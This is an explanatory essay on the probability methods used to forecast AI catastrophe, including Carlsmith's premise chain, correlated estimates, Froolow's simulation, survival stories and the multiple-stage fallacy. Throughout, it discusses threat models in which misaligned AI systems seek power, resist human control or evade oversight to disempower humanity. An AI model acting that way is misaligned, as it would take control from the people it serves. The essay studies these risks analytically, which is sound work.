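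A trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence that AI systems are dangerous and hard to control, but it would also give people a reason to control them better. The conditional probability of the next step has to account for both effects. Carlsmith's original 40% for disempowerment is already conditional on such a disaster. In the exchange, he said he had been thinking about revising it to reflect a stronger link between that much damage and complete disempowerment. Raising it to 60%, for instance, would increase his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

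### Links in the world and links in a worldview

Soares argues more generally that if the world has already followed the first one or two surprising steps on somebody's list, some underlying force probably makes the rest likely too. The later conditional probabilities should therefore be much higher than a cautious forecaster would naturally make them.

Carlsmith agreed and suggested that the underlying cause might be a sudden or concentrated jump in AI capabilities, or civilization's general incompetence at handling such problems. Another possibility he raised was that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long predicted disaster, is "right about stuff in general."

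The third candidate, Yudkowsky's being right, differs from the others because it links beliefs without causing anything. A sudden jump in capabilities would itself make several steps more likely, whereas if one of Yudkowsky's surprising predictions comes true, people only have reason to give more weight to his others. *Multiple stages of fallacy*, a post discussed below, has a good example of such a link. A trader loses money on Microsoft on Monday, on Walmart on Tuesday and on Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the companies and the reasons for the four trades are unrelated, because the same person's judgment led to all three losses.

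Carlsmith thought many of the links between his premises were of this sort. The ease of alignment seemed to him pretty uncorrelated, "in a metaphysical sense," with when advanced AI arrives and how well society responds; bad political decisions, for example, don't change how hard the technical problem is.

This seems right about the problem itself, but less so about whether people solve it in time. Researchers have less time to work on alignment if advanced systems arrive in five years than if they arrive in forty. Soares would give humanity much better odds if such systems came after 2070. Carlsmith's third premise concerns how much harder it will be to build safe systems than dangerous ones. That depends partly on what researchers have learned by then, so early arrival would itself make alignment harder to some extent.

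For someone who only wants a probability, both sorts of link count, and the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a forecaster considers two thinkers equally likely to be right. One gives each of three physically unrelated steps a 90% chance, and the other gives each 10%. The forecaster should give all three steps together a 36.5% chance, as in the two-world model, because each step that comes true is a reason to trust the first thinker more.

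The difference affects how much an intervention can achieve. In the two-world model, research that makes alignment easier would improve all three safeguards. If the steps are linked only because the same person predicted them, an improvement at one step does not make the others less likely.

### What Carlsmith's reviewers had in common

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post by a user called aront, looks for this sort of link in the reviews of Carlsmith's report. Most reviewers had given their own probability for each premise. The post converts these probabilities to logits (the logarithms of the odds), which keep differences near 0% and 100% visible, and examines whether reviewers who were more worried than the others about one premise tended to be more worried about another.

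The answer seemed to be yes, since more of the correlations were positive than would be likely by chance. One was between hard alignment and disempowerment. The post suggests that people who expect abrupt changes in general will expect both that alignment methods will break suddenly and that AI systems will become powerful suddenly. Another was between strong incentives to build AI and systems seeking power after deployment, perhaps because some reviewers think society is generally bad at resisting powerful incentives.

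The author has almost no trust in this result and offers it as an illustration. There were only about ten reviewers, one of whom had to be left out, and Soares's three-premise estimate had to be stretched to fit six premises. The significance test also wrongly assumes that the correlations are independent.

If the correlations held in a much larger sample, they would show that reviewers differ more in their overall outlook than in their views on single steps. They would not show that any reviewer had made a mistake, because a reviewer who gives high figures for both alignment and disempowerment may have conditioned correctly on the earlier premises. These differences in outlook matter when combining the reviewers' estimates, as the next example shows.

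### Froolow's simulation

In 2022 a health economist who writes as Froolow used a simulation to argue that the risk from out-of-control AI was much lower than most people in the field believed. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities with an interest in AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, but Froolow asked respondents to assume that human-level AI gets built and dropped the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then had a computer make 5,000 synthetic estimates. For each one, it picked a random respondent's answer to each question, so the answers could come from different people, and multiplied them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used the same method in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in a universe that seems to have so much room for them.

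Just over half of the synthetic estimates were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more. The results are lopsided because a single low answer makes the whole product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% would leave that unchanged. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The first objection is that picking each answer separately treats the steps as independent. One commenter imagined two forecasters, one giving 10% to each of the six steps and the other 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say about 47%. If a computer shuffles their answers, most of the synthetic forecasters are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, unlike either real forecaster. The average of the shuffled estimates is only 2.6%.

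Froolow accepted that this was the strongest objection to the method, but found only modest correlations in the survey, mostly involving the question about alignment. In reply to another comment, Froolow also worked out the result with each respondent's own answers kept together. Combining those figures with the original ones shows how much each choice matters:

| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
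|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Shuffling cut the ordinary average by almost half, though some of the difference between the rows may come from missing answers. Changing the type of average lowered the result much more, by a factor of six or more in both rows.

To take a geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n estimates, and converts the result back to a probability. This can be a reasonable way to combine several people's overall forecasts of the same event. But Froolow described the synthetic estimates as worlds we might live in, and the probability of an event across possible worlds is the ordinary average of its probability in each, weighted by how likely each world is. In the two-world model, the chance that all three safeguards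 fail is 72.9% if alignment is hard and 0.1% if it is easy. The ordinary average gives the correct answer, 36.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 4.9%.

Froolow's own results show the problem. If there is a 5% chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, which is more than 1.6%.

The comparison with the Fermi paradox is misleading because the two cases average different things. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilizations or none. The average would be five billion, but seeing none would be no surprise, because the chance of that was 50%. The average is a number of civilizations, while the question is about the chance of there being none. In the case of AI, the quantities being averaged are already probabilities of catastrophe, so their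 average is the overall probability of catastrophe.

Froolow replied that the spread of results mattered more than any single figure, because the best policy in a low-risk world may be very different from the best policy in a high-risk one. That is a good reason to find out which world we are in. In the two-world model, learning whether alignment is hard would be worth a great deal of research, because it would change the estimated risk from 36.5% to either 72.9% or 0.1%.

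But the survey cannot show how likely each sort of world is. Two respondents might both say 50%, one because they think the outcome really depends on something like a coin toss, and the other because they think alignment is either almost hopeless or almost trivial and can't tell which. At most, the survey shows that these 42 people, most of whom were already interested in the subject, gave an average estimate of about 17% when each followed their own reasoning from beginning to end.

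### Putting the common cause in the model

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith advises turning any factor that drives several premises into its own premise. If Donald Trump's chance of a nomination depends mostly on whether he is a very effective campaigner, he says, forecasters should ask about that directly and also include the cases where he wins without being one. Carlsmith's third premise already does some of this for alignment, since the later estimates all assume that safe systems are much harder to build. But "much harder" covers a wide range, and each later failure would suggest that the difficulty is toward the high end.

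When there are several steps and several causes, a Bayesian network makes the structure easier to see. In this diagram, arrows run from each factor to the factors that directly depend on it, and each factor has a probability for every combination of states of the factors that point to it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build nine of these networks, each for a different kind of cyberattack that criminals or governments might carry out with help from AI.

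The top node of each network is the AI system's score on tests of hacking ability, measured by the hardest task it can complete. Arrows run from this score to the chance of success at each stage of the attack, such as getting into a network or running malicious code there, and to the number of attackers and the damage a successful attack does. The score is therefore a common cause. A more capable system makes several stages easier at once, so their chances of success are correlated. Holding the score fixed removes this source of correlation.

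An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so Murray and colleagues multiply the stages' probabilities using the chain rule. To keep the experts' task manageable, they ask for the chance of success at each stage given only the AI system's score and success at the previous stage. This simplification is exact if an attacker can reach a stage only by completing every earlier one, but otherwise it can introduce an error. In the two-world model, considering only the previous failure gives the third safeguard an 82% chance of failing instead of the correct 89%, and gives a 33.6% chance that all three fail instead of 36.5%. The error would disappear if the forecaster knew whether alignment was hard. In the networks, knowing the AI system's score removes the error to the extent that the score explains the correlation between stages. It would not explain all of the correlation if, for example, some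 targets were worse defended than others at every stage.

The networks also account for links between one expert's opinions. For each draw, the computer picks one expert and takes all the figures from that person. If an expert thinks AI will help attackers at every stage, the whole calculation for that draw reflects that view, and the final distribution is a mixture of complete views. Froolow's simulation instead combined figures from different people in a single draw.

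Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified networks are enough to estimate the chance of a successful attack, but not to answer every question about how the stages are related. For instance, they do not give the probability that an attacker succeeds at one stage given success at another. Anyone who wanted to revise a forecast after seeing an early stage succeed would need to add that information.

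## Counting the other routes to disaster and to safety

Carlsmith's 5.1% covers only the route to disaster that his six premises describe. To estimate the total risk, we have to add the risk from other routes. We also have to look for other ways humanity could survive, since overlooking one would make the estimate too high.

### Adding routes that overlap

Suppose there is a 5% chance that misaligned AI systems seize power (A), and a 4% chance that a small group of people seizes power using AI systems that obey them (B). These add up to 9%, but some futures may contain both. A general could take over a country with obedient systems, for example, and later lose control of their successors. If there is a 2% chance of both, then out of every 100 possible futures, five contain A, four contain B, and two contain both. Adding five and four counts those two futures twice, so we subtract them once:

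P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 5% + 4% − 2% = 7%.

The overlap can't be larger than the less likely route, so the total must be between 5% and 9%. If the routes were independent, the overlap would be only 0.2% and the total 8.8%. An overlap of 2% makes sense if they share a cause, such as one company's systems suddenly becoming far more capable than everyone else's. A common cause therefore raises the chance that all the steps of a chain happen, but lowers the chance that at least one of several routes does, because the disasters occur together more often.

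With more than two routes, tracking every overlap is tedious. It is easier to put the routes in some order and ask how likely each one is if none of the earlier ones happens. In the example, A does not happen in 95% of futures, and B happens without A in 2%, so the probability of B given no A is about 2.1%. The total is 5% + 0.95 × 2.1%, which is again 7%. This method also avoids the question of whether two routes could both lead to human extinction in the same future.

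### Writing survival as a chain

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares suspects that Carlsmith's answer depends on which outcome he chose to write as a chain of claims. A forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain will tend to give each claim a probability near 50%. If disaster requires six such claims to all be true, its probability is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Carlsmith's rewording of the argument in terms of survival doesn't help, because it only restates the same answer as a 63 in 64 chance of survival.

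Soares therefore advises also writing survival as a chain of things that must all go right, then reconciling it with the chain for disaster. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is pretty easy, and AI researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares says these are not his own figures.

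A reader could find both chains plausible and still get a 5% risk from one and a 77.5% risk from the other. Carlsmith replied that the example was helpful but depended mainly on whether humanity needs all three conditions, which is far from certain. For example, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem.

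To see how much this matters, suppose that humanity is sure to survive if all three conditions hold, and has a chance s of surviving if at least one is missing. The chance of survival is then

0.225 + 0.775 × s.

If s is 50%, this comes to about 61%. It reaches 95% only if s is about 94%. So a reader who accepts the three figures and also Carlsmith's 5% must believe that humanity would almost always survive even with too little time, a hard alignment problem or careless researchers. They may have good reasons to believe this, but neither chain includes them.

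Carlsmith also argued more generally that some claims really are more conjunctive than others. One example is the prediction that you will be struck by lightning next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. This needs several unlikely things to happen, and no rewording will make it probable. He thinks a good formulation should list exactly the separate conditions the claim has. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but held that survival is one of the outcomes that needs several things to go right.

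Both seem partly right. Survival is disjunctive in one respect, since a single condition, such as dangerous AI systems remaining impossible to build, would be enough. But once many developers can build them, survival becomes more conjunctive, because every developer has to avoid releasing a system that nobody can stop. If 20 developers each have an independent 2% chance of releasing one, there is a 33% chance that at least one will.

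### Avoiding disaster and reaching safety

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a related complaint: Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how humanity might avoid a catastrophe. Lifland would more often ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, with safe, less advanced AI systems watching for dangerous ones while alignment research continues.

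Lifland thinks readers' estimates are biased downward because they tend to imagine a particular system and ask whether it would disempower humanity. On this view, they should ask whether the world will reach a point where no developer will deploy such a system. If that point is hard to reach, some of the premises deserve very high probabilities, but people are reluctant to assign them because numbers that high feel overconfident.

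Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general was too broad, because it would bring in the misuse of aligned systems, mediocre futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that the world needs to reach a state where nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that the report could have said more about this. Lifland answered that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

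The two approaches differ partly because they cover different periods, not just because of bias. If the world reaches 2070 without a catastrophe but also without any lasting protection, that counts as survival in Carlsmith's forecast but leaves Lifland's question unresolved. A constant 5% risk per decade would add up to about 40% over a century. A forecaster who gives a low figure for 2070 should therefore say whether they expect the danger to be over by then.

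### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, organize the whole problem around survival. They consider the next few thousand years and describe four main ways humanity could come through:

1. Technical plateau: the science is too difficult, so nobody ever builds AI systems powerful enough to destroy humanity.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to such systems.
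3. Alignment: people build such systems, but the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Their definition of doom covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a future in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It does not cover a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. That would count as an AI takeover in this report if it were permanent, so doom in their sense could be less likely than takeover.

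A technical plateau prevents catastrophe only if it withstands AI systems' own contributions to AI research and stops AI well short of superintelligence, because millions of systems with roughly human abilities might be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. A ban has to last for thousands of years even though each country and company could gain by breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident is one of the more plausible ways to get such a ban, and suggest that supporters of a ban should be ready to use an accident to argue for it.

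Indifference to people could be enough for an AI system to count as aligned, but an indifferent system might still compete with humans for resources or resist their attempts to control it. Svarc (2025) objects in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that such conflict would be destructive, since countries have conflicting goals and usually don't destroy one another. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that countries are deterred by the damage their rivals could do, and that humans may be unable to threaten a vastly more powerful AI system. This answer is good for superintelligent systems but weaker for the human-level systems that they also consider dangerous.

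Oversight has to work almost perfectly because small risks accumulate. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% each year, the chance of at least one over a thousand years would be about 63%. Cappelen and colleagues also expect developers who make a system safe to then build a more powerful one.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of that using the chain rule. They compare it to tossing up to four weighted coins, where the first to land heads saves humanity. The table shows their examples. The first four rows give the chance that each story succeeds if the ones above it fail.

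| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

So if each story has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%. The pessimist's chance of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but their chances of survival, about 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of only about three. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the larger ratio to survival.

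Because of the difficulties with each story, Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's figures and conclude that the chance of doom is significant, say at least 5%. In their supporting example, someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves a 20% chance of facing extremely powerful AI. To keep the total chance of doom below 5%, that person must think alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of succeeding. An optimist who has good reasons for believing this can still be right.

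Doom still requires four things to happen, just as it requires six in Carlsmith's version, so this is not the conjunctive account of survival that Soares asked for. Adding survival stories and giving each a noncommittal 50% would therefore lower the probability of doom in the same way, to about 0.1% with ten stories. The starting assumption does change, however. As Vredenburgh (2025) points out in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the usual assumption in debates is that humanity will continue, and the question is what could destroy it, whereas here the assumption is that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and the question is what could save it. Trying both assumptions is useful because a forecaster who gets a different answer from each has not yet settled on one.

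### Ways to survive that are not on the list

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the four survival stories may not be the only ones. In one alternative, many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. If the list leaves out ways to survive, the calculation gives an upper bound on the risk. Dung suggested combining it with models like Carlsmith's, which may give a lower bound.

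Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle and were happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but they doubted that their estimate was much too high. They compared making it to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter as reasons they might not. The list isn't complete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for some entirely different reason.

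The comparison is not very reassuring, because people know from long experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has watched a species survive the arrival of more powerful minds. Still, an extra survival story lowers the risk only a little unless it is fairly likely to work. If an unlisted story has a 10% chance of saving humanity when the other four fail, the moderate optimist's total risk falls from 6.25% to about 5.6%. A 50% chance would halve the original figure.

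The result is also not an upper bound on every disaster connected with AI. In the same replies, Cappelen and colleagues mention that the United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of their race to develop AI, without either country building a very powerful system. Under their calculation, that future would count as a technical or cultural plateau, and so as survival. We cannot treat Carlsmith's 5% as the lower bound and their figures as the upper bound, because his forecast ends in 2070 and theirs covers thousands of years.

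### Disasters with and without a catastrophe first

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) argues against using one multiplication for every route by which AI could lead to permanent disaster. Suppose someone scores AI systems from 0 to 1 on capability, autonomy, access to the outside world and persistence, and multiplies the scores to measure the danger. If any score is zero, the measured danger is zero. But a system with no direct access to the outside world can still do harm if a person acts on its advice, one that runs only once can have lasting effects, and terrorists could misuse one that has hardly any autonomy.

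Sienicki and Sienicki instead treat misaligned systems, human misuse, organizational failures and competitive pressure as separate pathways, each with its own relevant factors. They don't add the pathways together as if they were unrelated, since competition can weaken safeguards and misuse can involve an autonomous system, for example.

They then divide existential outcomes according to whether a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI happens. By an existential outcome they mean extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If Q is the chance of avoiding all three after a catastrophe, then

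P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe).

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, so the figures here are invented. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding a permanent loss after one, the chance of a catastrophe that leads to a permanent loss is 3%. If there is also a 2% chance that a permanent loss happens without a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment, the total chance of a permanent loss is 5%. The two chances can be added because they cover mutually exclusive cases.

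This division makes it harder to overlook futures in which people lose their influence for good without great damage. Carlsmith's chain leaves these out because its fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage. The division also shows why Q alone is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a safety measure halves the chance of catastrophe to 5%, mostly by preventing the kinds that people would have recovered from, and the catastrophe branch falls from 3% to 2.5%. Q then drops from 70% to 50%, even though the world is safer.

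The formula requires a forecaster who leaves out the second branch to say that its probability is zero. It does not determine how likely any of this is.

### How little people notice missing branches

Psychologists have tested how well people allow for causes that are missing from a list. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches. The full tree for a car that won't start had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and "all other problems." Participants estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

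Some students saw the full tree, and others saw one with three branches missing. If the second group had allowed for the missing branches, they would have counted those failures under "all other problems." The researchers later repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | What it should have been |
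|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues concluded that people overlooked causes they weren't shown, and that the mechanics were almost as bad as the students. This slightly understates how much better the mechanics did. With the same three branches missing, they moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other," compared with about 16% for the students, though the mechanics still overlooked more than half. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

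*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of their 1978 paper on these experiments) also reports that people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. A forecaster can therefore overestimate a danger by listing it in pieces, as well as underestimate one by leaving it out.

It is less clear why people neglect the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: causes that are not on the page may be hard to think of (availability), people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs in (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). All three could affect someone reading an expert's list of steps toward an AI catastrophe.

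The groups who saw shortened trees were small, with 16 to 29 people each. People know cars much better than AI takeovers, which should have made the missing branches easier to notice, so there is little reason to expect them to do better with AI.

A step-by-step estimate should include an explicit entry for "other routes" and state its size, even if the figure is rough. Carlsmith, for example, added a percentage point or two to his 5%. His main candidates were systems that people build without strong incentives, and cases where alignment is easy but people still get it wrong. He doubted that such cases made up anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Lifland put the six premises together at 30% and any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35% to 40%, which leaves 5 to 10 points for everything else. In both forecasts, the other routes make up between about a seventh and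 two-sevenths of the total.

The fault-tree results suggest that entries like these may be too small, but not by how much. The researchers could work out the right answer for "other" from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, but nobody has a full tree for AI. A forecaster could try several sizes and see whether the decision changes. With 5% for the named route and between 1% and 5% for the rest (not counting overlaps), the total is between 6% and 10%, and many decisions would be the same at either end. Someone who gives 5% to the named route and 30% to "other" should explain the 30%, because it makes up most of their estimate, and arguments about the steps of the named chain won't change the total much.

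## Errors that make catastrophe look too unlikely

Overlooking other routes is one of three mistakes that Yudkowsky groups together as the multiple-stage fallacy. His earlier name for it was the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy," because people who multiply stages in this way often say they are avoiding the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts. The three mistakes are:

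- The probabilities are not fully conditional. Even forecasters who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining that something surprising has happened changes their beliefs less than seeing it happen.
- Some of the stages are unnecessary, because the event could come about in another way.
- Every stage gets a middling probability, so a longer list produces a smaller answer. This tempts a motivated skeptic to add stages.

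The third mistake makes the total too low only when people's estimates for the stages are below the true probabilities. If ten stages each have a 95% chance, all ten will happen about 60% of the time, but a cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% will get 11%. When the estimates are above the true probabilities, the same mistake greatly exaggerates the danger. If four stages each have a 10% chance, a forecaster who gives each stage 30% will get 0.81% instead of 0.01%.

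### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom," which listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. Those figures multiply to 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%.

By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. If he had still had only a 50% chance of passing each of the other two, his overall chance would have been 25%, but it was 74% on prediction markets, where people bet on such events. Yudkowsky suggests that this meant about a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. Anyone who gave those figures in 2015 would have sounded overconfident.

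Poor conditioning on the last two stages explains only part of the low total. If we keep Silver's 50% for each of the first four stages and use the markets' 74% for the last two together, the total rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. The MetaFilter thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as later saying that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. The total would fall in that range if the first four stages had about a 61% to 67% chance each.

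The 74% is also a slightly unfair standard, because by March people knew how Trump had passed the first four stages. A forecaster in August had to allow for the possibility that he would barely pass them and come out weaker. The right conditional probability in August may therefore have been lower than 74%, though probably still well above 25%.

A single case can't show much about the method, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Trump's nomination is fairly good evidence that 2% was too low, because it was 7.5 times as likely if the right figure was 15%, but it doesn't show why. According to Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), Silver blamed the lack of a statistical model and also said that one event is hard to judge by. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the model and said that clear signs in the data had long pointed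 toward Trump. Someone who ignored those signs would have made a bad forecast even in one step. The example is also famous because the forecast failed. A method that gave 2% to every long shot in that crowded race would have looked good for nearly all of them.

### Kaufman's cryonics estimates

Yudkowsky's other example was a web page on cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. Its author, Jeff Kaufman, had estimated the chances of about 30 things that could go wrong. Yudkowsky called the page an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy.

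Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his figures were already conditional, as a footnote explained. For example, his probability that the cryonics organization would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also considered other routes to revival, but thought that scanning the frozen brain and running it as a computer simulation was far more likely than the rest. He gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance, because the chemicals that protect the body from freezing are so toxic. He also denied being a motivated skeptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work. Before building the model, he chose the probability that would persuade him to sign up, and he says he would have signed up if the result had been high enough.

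These are good answers to most of the criticism, but Kaufman concedes two points. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for unspecified reasons, and he later corrected this. He also agrees that it is really hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would imply.

A comment under Yudkowsky's essay shows how this could affect the result. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Somebody would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival, and most of the later failures would become less likely. Thinking through such explanations for each of 30 steps is hard, which is a practical reason to use fewer steps.

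The multiplication is still correct, because the chain rule is exact and only the inputs can be wrong. A critic who says "multiple-stage fallacy" therefore needs to identify a figure that is too low, an unnecessary stage or a missing route. Yudkowsky goes further and recommends never reasoning this way. That seems too strong, because someone who estimates the whole event directly still makes assumptions about the steps, and nobody else can check them until they are written down.

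### Whether splitting makes forecasts worse

Researchers could test whether splitting makes forecasts less accurate by having people forecast many events both as a whole and in stages, then comparing both sets of forecasts with what happened. Yudkowsky's two examples provide much weaker evidence. One forecast failed, and the other is unresolved because nobody has been revived.

Kaufman gives the example of a conversion funnel. Businesses often predict how many people will become customers by estimating how many will complete each step on the way. He says these estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can usually count how many people complete each step and correct its estimates. People forecasting an AI takeover have no such counts, so estimating each step may not work as well for them.

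Some people report that splitting an argument into steps lowered their estimates. Kaufman says he became far more skeptical of cryonics after working through the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, suspected before they started that their answer would be below 10%, and were surprised to get 0.4%. However, Carlsmith's estimate from six premises was slightly higher than his estimate from three. We don't know which estimate was more accurate in any of these cases.

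Splitting an event into steps that must all happen can make it look too unlikely, but splitting it into alternative causes, any of which would be enough, can have the opposite effect, as in the fault-tree experiments.

Forecasting tournaments provide some indirect evidence about middling probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that the psychologist Philip Tetlock made group forecasts more accurate by moving them closer to 0% or 100%. If a diverse group said 30%, the adjusted forecast might be 15% or 10%. This helps because each member may have different evidence pointing the same way, and a simple average doesn't add that evidence up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this as a reason for readers to lower their overall estimates. But if each step's probability is also an average of several experts' estimates, the same adjustment would raise an 80% step, and so raise the product. The finding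 does not show whether to adjust the steps or the total.

A forecaster is less likely to overlook other routes to disaster when using a conditional tree, which includes the branches where a step fails. Suppose there is a 40% chance that companies build very capable AI agents by some date, a 30% chance of disaster if they do, and a 5% chance if they don't. Multiplying along the chain gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%, which leaves out disasters that happen without such agents. Including them adds 0.6 × 0.05 = 3%, for a total of 15%. The overall chance of disaster must lie between 5% and 30%, so if the forecaster's direct estimate falls outside that range, at least one of these estimates is wrong.

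### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast is a good test because they knew about Silver's mistake and tried to avoid it. Allyn-Feuer led AI product work at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. They defined "transformative" AGI strictly, as AGI that can do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of training and of any robot body it needs.

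| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
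| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether their framework is a trick, since multiplying ten uncertain figures almost always produces a small number. As a check, they use it to estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 and get 41%. This shows the framework can produce a large number, but not that the figures for 2043 are right. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the first three steps. For 2100, they raise the first from 60% to 85% and the third from 16% to 75%, and drop the second because AGI would have plenty of time to learn at human speed.

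They also say that their probabilities are properly conditional, and in some places this is clearly true. For example, they raise their estimate of the risk of war because a country might attack if a rival were about to build AGI. When a reader complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the steps were correlated, the reply was that several were indeed "massively correlated" and that the 46% for chip production would have been much lower without the earlier steps.

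The last five steps are harder to defend. If the world has already built enough chips, power plants and robots by 2043, then no war or depression prevented it from doing so. Read literally, the last five steps should therefore have probabilities close to 100%. The paper makes more sense if its first five estimates assume no such interruption, but then those estimates must not already be lowered to account for wars or depressions. Removing the last five steps raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 1.1%.

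The chip step may also have a conditioning problem. Its 46% is an average over seven equally weighted cases, which range from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) to more than a billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume 50 chips per wafer, about a trillion hours of AI labor a year, and future chips that each cost $2.50 an hour and do 100 times as much work for the money as those of 2023. On those assumptions, a billion wafers would cost about $1,100 for each hour of labor, and 100 million would cost about $110. If an earlier step has already established that AI labor costs less than $25 an hour, the three most demanding cases are impossible, and the average of the other four is 79%.

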